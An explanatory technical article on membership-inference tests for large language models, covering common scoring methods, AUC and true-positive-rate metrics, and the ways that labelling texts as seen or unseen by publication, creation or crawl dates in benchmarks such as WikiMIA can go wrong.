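# Using publication and release dates to label seen and unseen text in membership-inference evaluation

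## What a membership test measures and why it needs known labels

Membership inference is the task of working out from a trained machine-learning model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. For a large language model, the item is a piece of text, such as a news article, a page of a novel or an exam question. The model being tested is called the target model. A text that was in its training data is a member, or "seen", and any other text is a non-member, or "unseen". Papers usually call these tests membership inference attacks because the method developed in privacy research, where the person running the test is an adversary trying to learn about the people in a dataset.

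Membership tests are still used to audit privacy. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of health data. Someone who learns that a patient's record was in a study's case group, rather than its control group, learns something about that patient's illness. Language models brought further uses. Evaluators want to know whether benchmark questions leaked into training (test-set contamination), because a model that trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. Authors and publishers want evidence that a company trained on their work, and *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) connects this to lawsuits such as New York Times v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI. Developers who have tried to remove material from a finished model (machine unlearning)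 need a way to check that it worked.

Each of these uses depends on the test's error rate. A publisher who tells a court that a test flagged its articles must expect to be asked how often the same test flags articles the model never trained on. Measuring that rate requires texts already known to be in or out of the training data. Most developers keep their training data secret, so researchers often infer this from dates, counting text older than the model as seen and newer text as unseen. Much of the published evidence on how well membership tests work on language models relies on these date labels.

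### From a text to a verdict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text x of n tokens, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Well-predicted text has a low loss. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss on the training texts, so a member should have a somewhat lower loss than if the developer had left it out. A membership test turns the loss, or something related to it, into a single number called the score. If the score is above a threshold, the tester calls the text a member.

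The formulas below are signed so that a higher score means "more likely a member". Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) use the opposite sign for the same five scores in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*. When combining code from two sources, it is worth checking that the signs match, because a reversed sign turns a result of 0.7 into 0.3.

### Five common scores

The simplest score, which goes back to Yeom and colleagues, is the loss with its sign reversed:

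loss score = −L(x)

Using loss as a membership score relies on models fitting their training texts better than other texts, but some text is easy for any model. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a study of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, found that the model gave high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to a single phrase repeated many times, and many such strings ranked near the top. Three of the other scores therefore compare the loss with an estimate of the text's difficulty.

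reference score = L_ref(x) − L(x)

Here L_ref is the loss under a second model that did not train on x, so a text that the target model predicts unusually well by comparison is suspected of being in its training data. A good reference model is hard to find because its training data should be similar to the target's but barely overlap with it, and most developers collect text from the same public web. Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models, and most performed poorly.

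zlib score = −L(x) / zlib(x)

The denominator is the text's size in bytes after compression with zlib, a general-purpose compression program. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) explains that training tunes a model to its members, while zlib has not been tuned to them. Repetitive text compresses to very little, which lowers its score. In the GPT-2 study, the researchers inspected 100 high-ranking samples of the model's own output under each method. They found 9 memorised samples when they ranked by the model's predictions alone, and 59 when they ranked with zlib. Because the loss is an average per token while the compressed size grows with the text, longer texts get higher scores, so a tester should cut all texts to a common length first.

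neighbourhood score = (1/m) · Σ L(x̃ⱼ) − L(x)

The x̃ⱼ are m "neighbours" of x, copies with a word or so replaced. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) reason that a sensible swap should hardly change the loss. If the original has a much lower loss than its neighbours, that suggests the model trained on that exact wording. They generated the swaps with BERT, a model that fills in masked words, so the test needs no reference model.

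Min-K% Prob = average of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that an unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that a seen text tends to contain fewer. Their score averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens that are least probable, and they settled on k = 20. For a text of 50 tokens, the score is the average over the ten least probable.

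### AUC and the true positive rate

To find out whether a score works, a tester computes it for known members and known non-members. The most common summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each member with each non-member gives nine pairs. The member at 0.9 scores higher than all three non-members, and the members at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two, the ones at 0.3 and 0.2. The member therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair.

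AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true positive rate (TPR), the share of members above the threshold, against the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members above it, as the threshold moves. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 gives a TPR of one third and an FPR of zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 puts all the members and one of the three non-members above it.

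TPR at a fixed FPR reports one point on that curve, such as the share of members correctly identified when the threshold misclassifies 1% of non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is the figure that matters for privacy and recommends an FPR of 0.1% or less. To show how averages can mislead, it describes an image classifier on which predicting membership from the loss was 60% accurate overall but identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which were rated most likely to be members, the predictions were right 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, they were always right. The loss was therefore useful for recognising non-members but not for showing that any particular image was a member. Measuring TPR at a low FPR requires a large sample, because with 1,000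 non-members an FPR of 1% depends on only ten texts.

AUC needs no threshold, but classifying a particular text does, and the threshold is set using labelled texts. Shi and colleagues did this when they applied Min-K% Prob to GPT-3. They used 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised as members and 50 books first published in 2023 as non-members. They cut 100 snippets from each book and chose the threshold that classified these 10,000 snippets most accurately. They then ran the test on 100 books from Books3, a collection that includes copyrighted works, and it flagged more than half of the snippets as members in nearly 90% of the books. If books from 2023 differ from older books in any way that affects the score, both the threshold and the 90% figure are wrong.

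### The game behind the numbers

An AUC of 0.78 is evidence about membership only if membership is the only difference between the two groups. Privacy researchers ensure this by defining the test as a game between a challenger and an adversary. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes one version as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a pool of data and trains a model on it.
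2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side, the challenger picks a text at random from the training set; on the other, a text at random from the rest of the pool.
3. The adversary receives the text, queries the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

Yeom and colleagues prove what the random draw buys, for a slightly different version in which the second kind of text is a fresh draw from the distribution that supplied the training set. Consider an adversary who has the text x and has not yet queried the model. Because the coin is fair, Bayes' rule gives the odds of membership as

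P(member | x) / P(non-member | x) = P(x | member) / P(x | non-member)

Members and non-members come from the same distribution, so the two probabilities on the right are equal and the odds are even for every x. The text alone therefore doesn't help the adversary tell them apart, and any success above chance must come from the model.

This guarantee fails if members and non-members come from different distributions. Suppose 30% of the non-members mention an event that no member mentions. Without using the target model, a rule that ranks texts lacking the mention above texts containing it would rank the member higher in 30% of member/non-member pairs and tie on the rest, for an AUC of 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. A real membership score can pick up the same difference, because the name of an unfamiliar event tends to get a low probability, and Min-K% Prob scores a text by its least probable tokens.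 The resulting AUC combines the trace left by training with the difference between the groups, and the two can't be separated from the AUC alone.

*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the membership-inference game. In the fixed-record version, the researcher trains many models, some with a given text and some without it. In the fixed-model version, the researcher tests one model on many texts, each randomly included in or left out of its training set. The fixed-model version yields a false positive rate averaged over texts, but a copyright claimant needs the chance that a model trained without their particular text would still be flagged as having seen it. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which these two rates differ. When the model isn't trained on a text x, its loss on x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while its loss on every other unseen text is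 always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has a false positive rate of zero across the other texts, yet it would wrongly flag x half the time.

### Why researchers turned to dates

The game is easy to run on a small scale. Mattern and colleagues split a corpus of 120,000 news summaries in half and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on one half. At an FPR of 1%, the loss score identified 3.5% of members and the neighbourhood score identified 8.3%. Fine-tuning on a small corpus is very different from pretraining, where the data run to trillions of tokens and the model is typically trained on each text about once.

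In the largest attempt to close that gap, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of web text, which reached 100 million examples in the largest setting. With so many models, they could estimate how the loss on each text is distributed with and without training on it, which gives a much stronger attack than any of the five scores above. Even so, under ordinary training conditions with a single pass over the data, the AUC stayed between 0.55 and 0.70. That range is a useful comparison when a score that needs little compute is reported to reach 0.8 on a large pretrained model, though it comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

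Nobody outside the developer can repeat this for a commercial model. The training data are secret, so outsiders cannot draw from the same pool, and even one training run is too expensive for an evaluation, let alone hundreds. A developer can make the fixed-model game possible at almost no extra cost by setting aside a random held-out split before training and publishing it, but few do.

Outsiders do have the finished model, a release date and some knowledge of which sources developers commonly use. According to Meeus and colleagues, two groups first built evaluation sets from these in 2023. They took older documents from popular training sources as presumed members, and documents that appeared in the same sources after the model's training cutoff (the date after which the developer says it collected no more data) as presumed non-members. A collection assembled this way, after the model exists,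 is called a post-hoc set. The non-member label is more reliable, because a text about an event that had not yet happened can hardly have been in the training data, while the member label is a guess about what the developer collected.

The method requires no retraining and no cooperation from the developer, and it spread quickly. Meeus and colleagues count at least ten new membership tests that researchers evaluated on post-hoc sets. But because dates rather than random assignment separate the two groups, anything that changes with time differs between them along with membership. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, still describe subtle differences between members and non-members as a threat to the validity of evaluations, and Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, list poor alignment between the two groups among the main faults of existing benchmarks. How much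 these differences distort an evaluation depends on how the set is built. Most later work copied or reused WikiMIA, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues built from Wikipedia pages about events.

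## How WikiMIA labels text by date

WikiMIA contains short passages from Wikipedia pages about events. For any language model from the right period, half the passages are presumed members and half are presumed non-members. Shi and colleagues released WikiMIA in October 2023 with Min-K% Prob. Wikipedia suits the purpose because many developers train models on it and its software records the date of every page's creation and every later edit.

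### The procedure

1. Shi and colleagues set 1 January 2023 as the dividing date for non-members. Through Wikipedia's API, an interface that lets programs fetch pages, they retrieved pages that belonged to the event category and had a creation date after 1 January 2023.
2. For members, they collected event pages created before 2017. They wanted the set to work for models such as LLaMA, GPT-NeoX and OPT, which all came out after 2017 and whose developers trained them on copies of Wikipedia.
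3. They dropped pages without meaningful running text, such as those titled "Timeline of ..." or "List of ...".
4. Only 394 recent pages remained, so they drew 394 older pages at random to match.
5. They cut the texts to 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens and reported results for each length separately, because short texts are harder to classify and the ranking of the tests can change with length.
6. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the texts, to find out whether a test still recognises a member after someone has reworded it.

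In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) count 776 texts in the 32-token version of WikiMIA, which works out to 387 members and 389 non-members. With so few non-members, a false positive rate of 5% means misclassifying about 19 texts, and a rate of 1% means misclassifying about four.

Shi and colleagues give two cutoff dates for members. They collected pages created "before 2017" but drew the final 394 from "pre-2016" pages, which, read literally, excludes pages from 2016. The difference doesn't affect the labels, since pages from 2016 are also old enough to count as members for all of these models, but it widens the gap between the newest members and the oldest non-members from six years to seven. They also write "post-2023" for anything after 1 January 2023, as other authors do, although the term literally means 2024 onwards.

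Some later papers give dates that don't match the original. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) describes a single dividing line at "2023/10", with members before it and non-members after. Shi and colleagues released the set that month, so it could hardly contain 394 pages created later. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) puts the members before 20 March 2017 and the non-members after 1 February 2018, but neither date appears in the original procedure.

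The second restatement has a more serious problem, because Yu and colleagues used the set on Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5, all released in 2024. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *MIA-Tuner* that WikiMIA is valid only for models released or pretrained before January 2023. Developers of 2024 models could easily have collected pages from 2018, and quite possibly from 2023. On each model, the best of three standard scores reached an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.60, which Yu and colleagues attribute to weak traces of memorisation in modern models. The AUC would also move towards 0.5 if the models had trained on text labelled as non-member.

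### What the labels assume

Labeling a page as a member requires assuming that the page existed before the developer collected its data, that the developer used Wikipedia, and that the page remained after filtering and sampling. Labeling text as a non-member requires assuming only that it did not exist when data collection ended.

Shi and colleagues describe the method as accurate, general and dynamic. By accurate they mean that text about an event after pretraining is guaranteed to be absent from the training data. They chose events because other new pages may contain old text. A page created in 2023 about a historical figure may repeat sentences that had been online for years, and a new page on an ordinary topic may be little more than an updated version of an old one. The guarantee covers only the non-members. For the members, they note that Wikipedia is a common training source, which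 makes the label likely to be correct but doesn't prove it for any single page.

The WikiMIA paper calls its benchmark general, meaning that one set works for many models because it isn't tied to a particular training corpus. This is an advantage over sets drawn from published training data, which work only for models trained on those data. It also explains the long gap between the member and non-member dates. A set meant for every model released since 2017 has to take its members from before 2017, even if the model under test has a 2022 cutoff and members from 2021 would have worked as well.

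The third property is that the set is dynamic. The pipeline runs automatically, so anyone can collect newer non-members when newer models appear. Shi and colleagues promised to keep updating the set, but other groups built the later versions, WikiMIA-24 and WikiMIA-25.

### The dates of a text and the dates of a model

"Older than the model" is ambiguous because both the text and the model have several dates. A Wikipedia passage has separate dates for the event it describes, the page's creation, the last edit, and its capture for a training set by a crawler or a database dump (a complete copy of the site). The model has a training cutoff and a release date.

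Shi and colleagues describe their non-members as events that occurred after the start of 2023, but their two filters check the page's category and creation date. A new page can be about an older event, since Wikipedia's volunteers still write pages about old battles and elections. A page created in February 2023 about an election in 1920 would pass both filters, although much of its content could have been in the training data in other forms. Fu and colleagues describe selecting non-members by when the event happened, which avoids this problem.

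Edits are a bigger problem for member labels. Wikipedia's API returns the current version of a page unless the user asks for an earlier one, so the text of a page created in 2014 may include sentences that someone added last month. The creation date shows that some version of the page existed in 2014, but the passage in the test set may never have been in any training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses version dates instead, pairing a page's text at the end of 2016 with its text after edits in 2024 or later.

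The crawl date determines what a model could have trained on, and it is the date outsiders are least likely to know. A training cutoff applies to the training data as a whole, so a developer who announces a cutoff of June 2024 may have used a copy of Wikipedia from January. A page created in March would then be a non-member even though it predates the cutoff.

The training cutoff and the release date are the easiest dates to confuse, and papers often use both. Meeus and colleagues first say that post-hoc sets rely on the model's release date, then a few sentences later say that the non-members come from after its training cutoff. The two dates are usually months apart. For example, GPT-4o has a training cutoff in late 2023 and was released in mid-2024, according to Hallinan and colleagues.

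Suppose a developer stops collecting training data for a model at the end of June 2024 and releases the model in December 2024, and someone creates a Wikipedia page in September 2024. A tester who divides texts at the release date will label the page "seen" because it predates the release. That label is wrong because the page did not exist when data collection ended. Dividing at the training cutoff gives the correct label, "unseen".

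The release date is still useful for choosing non-members. A text written after the release can't have been in the training data, whatever cutoff the developer reports. A cautious tester can therefore take members from well before the cutoff and non-members from after the release, and discard everything in between, including the September page. The drawback is a longer time gap between the two groups.

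WikiMIA doesn't quite follow this rule. Shi and colleagues say they used the release date, but Meta released LLaMA, one of their target models, in February 2023. A page created in January 2023 therefore counts as a non-member even though it is older than LLaMA. That label is correct only if Meta copied Wikipedia before 2023. The condition that a model must have been released before 2023 would, if applied strictly, exclude LLaMA, although many later papers report WikiMIA results on it.

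Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, wanted to test Google's Gemini models on WikiMIA-24, whose non-members start in March 2024. The oldest version that Google still offered, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. Fu and colleagues published the set in August 2024, so its non-members could date from March to August, and more than half of that period fell before the cutoff. Testers can avoid this mismatch with an open-weight model by using an older version, but a company may have withdrawn every suitable version of a commercial model.

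### The first results

Shi and colleagues tried six scores on five models, ranging from 2.8 billion parameters (Pythia-2.8B) to 66 billion (OPT-66B). Averaged over the models and over the original and paraphrased texts, Min-K% Prob had the highest AUC, 0.72, followed by the loss score with 0.67. They report this difference of 0.05 as a 7.4% improvement, which is relative to 0.67. At an FPR of 5%, even the best score, Min-K% Prob, missed more than three quarters of members. It identified 22.2% of them, compared with 20.6% for the zlib score and 19.3% for the loss score.

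An AUC of 0.72 is high for a test that needs no retraining. It is just above the range that Hayes and colleagues reached with thousands of retrained models.

The AUC rose with model size and text length. Shi and colleagues attribute both effects to memorisation, since larger models can memorise more and longer texts contain more that a model could have memorised. Text length may also raise the AUC because longer passages contain more names and years that distinguish 2023 from 2016.

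The paraphrases raise a similar doubt. Rewording a member should weaken any trace of its exact wording, yet the average AUC of Min-K% Prob fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, and the loss score's AUC stayed at about 0.67. The zlib score's AUC fell more, from 0.70 to 0.61. The models may have learned the content of the pages and not just the wording, but a paraphrase also keeps the original's topic and dates, which differ between the two groups whether or not a model trained on either. Meeus and colleagues later separated the groups almost perfectly with a classifier that counts words, without querying a model.

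The AUC was higher on books than on Wikipedia. The 100 books that Shi and colleagues used to set the threshold for GPT-3 are now known as BookMIA. ChatGPT had memorised half of them, and the other half were from 2023. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.88 on BookMIA's 512-word snippets, and the loss score had an AUC of 0.84. The snippets are twice as long as the longest WikiMIA texts, which should help, but the choice of members probably helps more. Books that a model has demonstrably memorised are the easiest members to recognise, so 0.88 is a poor guide to how Min-K% Prob would do on an obscure novel that appeared in the training data once.

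### Sets built on the same rule

In *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and called the result StackMIA. They took posts from its 20 largest sites. A post counts as a member if both the question and its answers date from before 1 January 2017, and as a non-member if it dates from 1 January 2023 or later. They kept only the questions, and removed any that contained code or formulas or that users had asked repeatedly. They selected about 2,000 non-member posts from each month, so a tester can start from whichever month suits the model. Their experiments used a subset of 8,267 texts, StackMIAsub, with non-members from 1 May 2023 onwards.

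ArXivMIA, from Liu and colleagues, consists of 2,000 abstracts of computer science and mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv. Only the non-members are labelled by date, as abstracts published since the start of 2024. The members come from RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, and Liu and colleagues tested models known to have been trained on it. For any other model, the member label is a guess, as in WikiMIA. Membership tests scored lower on ArXivMIA than on WikiMIA, which Liu and colleagues attribute to abstracts being rarer online and harder to memorise than Wikipedia pages. Abstracts also seldom mention dates, as Meeus and colleagues point out, so dates in the text are less likely to reveal membership.

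Fu and colleagues built WikiMIA-24 by following the WikiMIA procedure, with non-members from after 1 March 2024. In the introduction, they count every article from before March 2024 as a member, but in the methods section they restrict members to pages created before 2017. They also call the texts from after March 2024 "member data" in the methods section, which is evidently a slip. Hallinan and colleagues, who used the set a year later, describe the members as articles from before 2017.

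Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25 to test recent commercial models, including GPT-5-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5. It is larger than the original, with 759 pairs of members and non-members at a length of 32 words, 875 at 64 and 529 at 128. To limit query costs, they ran their main comparison on 120 members and 120 non-members.

| Set | Presumed members | Presumed non-members |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (2023) | Wikipedia event pages created before 2017 | Event pages created after 1 January 2023 |
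| BookMIA (2023) | Books that ChatGPT had memorised | Books first published in 2023 |
| StackMIA (2024) | Stack Exchange posts from before 1 January 2017 | Posts from 1 January 2023 onwards |
| ArXivMIA (2024) | Abstracts in the RedPajama dataset | Abstracts published since the start of 2024 |
| WikiMIA-24 (2024) | Wikipedia event pages created before 2017 | Events after 1 March 2024 |
| WikiMIA-25 (2026) | Events added to Wikipedia from January 2015 to December 2016 | Events added from March to September 2025 |

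*Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes PatentMIA, a Chinese-language set that separates member patents from non-members by priority date, normally the day the inventor first filed. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after that date. This delay makes the non-member labels safer, because a patent first filed after a model's release became public even later. But some member labels may be wrong, since a patent filed a year before the cutoff may not have been public when the developer collected the data.

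Each update to WikiMIA used later non-members but kept the same date range for members. The minimum gap between a member and a non-member has therefore grown from about six years in WikiMIA to seven in WikiMIA-24 and eight in WikiMIA-25. Testing a model with a 2026 cutoff will require even later non-members, and the gap will grow to more than nine years unless the builder also uses later members.

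## When a date gives the wrong label

Either date-based label can be wrong, but "seen" is more likely to be wrong than "unseen", because no developer trains on everything that was online before the cutoff.

### Old text that the model never saw

Some text published before a model's cutoff never reaches its developer. Many training sets draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of part of the web, called dumps. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from recent dumps over copyright concerns and stopped collecting new ones. In *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, the monthly number of articles drops from about mid-2023, and outlets that block the crawler may be under-represented after that. A newspaper article from 2024 is therefore less likely to be in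 the training data than one from 2019, even if the model has a 2026 cutoff.

Crawlers also miss pages that nobody has blocked. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls of German university websites and cite an estimate that a single crawl reaches about half of the pages it could. They lost 58% of the 1.88 billion web-page captures in those crawls because their software extracted no text or too little to keep.

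Developers then discard much more on purpose. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reconstruction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA. An old web page had to get through four steps to end up in the Common Crawl part of that dataset.

1. The page had to be in one of five Common Crawl snapshots, one from each year from 2019 to 2023.
2. It had to survive the removal of duplicates.
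3. A small language model trained on Wikipedia sorted pages into "head", "middle" and "tail" by how predictable their text was. Weber and colleagues threw away the tail.
4. A classifier scored the remaining pages by their resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites, and anything below 0.25 was out.

Meta did not disclose which five snapshots it used for LLaMA or the details of its classifier, so outsiders cannot run an old page through the same steps to see whether it would be kept.

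A page that would pass every filter may still be missing from the training data if the dataset includes only a sample of such pages. The Pile, the open dataset used to train the Pythia models, includes 22 randomly chosen chunks of the 3,679 in Common Crawl, so a page that appeared in only one chunk had a 0.6% chance of inclusion. The Pile also includes a Wikipedia dump from March 2020. If a Wikipedia page was online in 2018, that is good evidence that a model trained on the Pile saw it, but the same date is almost no evidence for an ordinary web page.

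Even when a developer used a document, it may not have used the passage in the test set. Meta removed everything before the first section of the arXiv papers it prepared for LLaMA, which normally includes the abstract. LLaMA could therefore have been trained on a paper without its abstract, unless the abstract also appeared in a crawled web page. Deduplication can have a similar effect. It normally keeps one copy of a repeated text, so the text is still a member. But the builders of C4, a cleaned version of one Common Crawl dump from April 2019, kept only one occurrence of any repeated run of three sentences, so some pages lost passages that also appeared elsewhere.

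Later edits can also make a member label wrong, as they can in WikiMIA. LLaMA's Wikipedia text dates from June to August 2022 and RedPajama's from 20 March 2023, so a sentence added in December 2022 could be in RedPajama's but not in LLaMA's. Other websites change too. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to fetch a sample of the web pages in their archive, which goes back to 2012. They could still download 36%, and only 5% gave exactly the archived text.

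Date filters in search engines don't screen out later edits to a page. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audits Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page that Google dated before the cutoff date contained major information from after it. The causes included later updates to the page and boxes of related content. The problem was worst for the earliest cutoff dates, probably because older pages have had more time to change. Presumed members are usually the oldest texts in an evaluation set, so they are the most exposed to this problem.

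### Effective cutoffs

A training set may contain several versions of a page, one of which the model fits best. Cheng and colleagues call the date of that version the model's effective cutoff for the source, and they estimate it without access to the training data.

They took the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages and collected the version of each page that was current in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then ran a model on the first 512 tokens of each version and recorded the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a low value again means the model predicted the text well. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. Every month has the same pages, so the comparison isn't between easy and hard topics.

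The estimate was stable across model sizes in the Pythia and LLaMA families. About 100 pages were enough, but with 50 the curves became erratic. The lowest point on a curve is often a shallow dip, so Cheng and colleagues advise treating the effective cutoff as a range of dates.

| Models | Newest Wikipedia dump in the training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
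| FalconRW | None | Around January 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff is almost four years older than its Wikipedia dump. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org from its training data, which otherwise ran to February 2023. FalconRW still has an effective cutoff for Wikipedia because the data included copies of Wikipedia pages from other websites. A tester who labelled every old Wikipedia page "unseen" because of this exclusion would get some of those labels wrong.

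To check these dates, Cheng and colleagues searched the open training sets for documents resembling their Wikipedia pages and matched each to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023, and the largest group dated from around mid-2019, as did the versions with the lowest perplexity.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" found that a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one, partly because near-duplicates survive deduplication. C4 contained copies of a page that differed only in whitespace, other datasets had copies that differed only in citation numbers, and RedPajama had some exact duplicates. Older copies of a page can therefore far outnumber the one in a recent dump. The Pythia models allow a comparison, because their developers trained one set on the Pile and another on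 a deduplicated version. Deduplication removed the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 Wikipedia dump but left many older copies, and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

The other cause is that new Common Crawl dumps contain many old pages. A 2023 dump contains Wikipedia versions going back to 2016. In the German university crawls, the share of web-page tokens that no earlier crawl had captured fell from 92% in February 2013 to 41% in June 2025. For PDFs, the share in June 2025 was 8%.

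An effective cutoff can help with choosing members, but not non-members. If a model trained on RedPajama has an effective cutoff of 2019 for Wikipedia, the 2019 version of a page is a better guess at what the model saw than the 2023 version. But the model also trained on the March 2023 dump, so anyone who used the 2019 cutoff to label Wikipedia pages created in 2021 as non-members would mislabel most of them.

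### New text that the model did see

Text from after a model's cutoff is unseen only if training data collection stopped there, and a published cutoff may cover only the first stage of training. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by language models, Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data end in September 2025, but its post-training data (used to refine the model afterwards) run to May 2026. The same review found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers don't publish cutoffs to separate training data from test data, so nobody should treat them as a guarantee.

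Some developers give two cutoff dates for a model. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes a training data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. A tester who used the January date would label six months of possible training text "unseen".

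Questions about dated facts can show that a stated cutoff is too early. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month and looked for the first month in which a model's accuracy had dropped to its later, lower level. For GPT-6 Astra, whose official cutoff is 30 April 2026, that month was June, so the model apparently still knew something about May. It was also June for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official cutoff is 16 February 2026. The evidence on Sol is weaker, because its month ranged from March to June when they resampled the questions, and March would fit the official cutoff.

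A drop in accuracy doesn't show that later text is unseen, because a model may have trained on some of that text without learning enough to answer questions about it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Li and colleagues put the drop at February 2025, which matches Anthropic's reliable knowledge cutoff, but the training data continue to July. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a similar benchmark, puts the end of GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge at September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that it attributes to OpenAI (*Beyond Passing Tests* gives June 2024). The model's self-reported cutoff, September 2021, is even earlier.

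Models that developers keep updating pose a different problem because their training data have no single end date. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines membership separately for each version, or snapshot, of such a model. Every update can insert texts and remove others, for instance after a deletion request. A text is a member of a snapshot if the most recent update that involved it inserted it, or if it was in the original training set and no update has touched it since. Suppose the developer removes a post from the original set in the second update and restores it in the fifth. The post is a member of the original model and the first snapshot, a non-member of the next three, and a member again from the fifth. No single dividing date labels the post correctly for all these versions. Commercial providers often put a date in a snapshot's name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06",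 and a tester should label texts for one named snapshot rather than for the product.

A new page can also contain old text. Duan and colleagues collected Wikipedia pages created between August 2023 and January 2024, and they note that these pages need not be about recent topics. On average, 13.9% of the seven-word sequences in these pages already appeared in the Pile, which dates from 2020. Much of this overlap is presumably stock phrasing, but the creation date can't be used to tell stock phrasing from copied paragraphs.

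### Publication dates and crawl dates

Sometimes the recorded date of a text is wrong. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), which reconstructs a missing stretch of the news database GDELT, takes publication dates from web page metadata. For 8,062 records (2.9% of the total), a web archive had captured the page before its recorded publication date. The software may have extracted the wrong date, or the page may have changed after the capture. This check only catches pages that an archive saved before the recorded date, so the real share of wrong dates could be higher. If an article's recorded date is too late, it can be labeled a non-member even though the model trained on it.

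Crawl dates are harder to get wrong, but they give only an upper bound on when someone wrote the text, as explained in *DHPLT* (2026), a set of web corpora for studying how word meanings change. A text that first appears in a 2025 crawl, for example, could be of any age. A crawl date before the cutoff therefore supports a member label, but a crawl date after the model's release is little evidence that the text is unseen.

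The choice between publication date and crawl date matters less for news, because Common Crawl collected most of the articles in *Infini-News* within the month of publication. For other web pages, a tester who wants reliable non-members needs evidence in the text itself, such as a mention of an event that happened after training ended.

### What counts as the same text

Whether an earlier revision or a reworded copy makes a text "seen" is a matter of definition. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, make the choice explicit with an indicator b(x, x′), which equals 1 if two texts count as the same and 0 if they don't. With D for the training data of a model M, the label of a text x is

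f(M, x) = 1 if D contains some x′ with b(x, x′) = 1, and 0 otherwise

A label of 1 means "seen". Researchers choose b themselves. Requiring an exact match can miss text the model has seen, because developers clean, filter and mask their data, so the version in the training set often differs slightly from the public one. Meta, for example, stripped hyperlinks and other formatting from LLaMA's Wikipedia pages.

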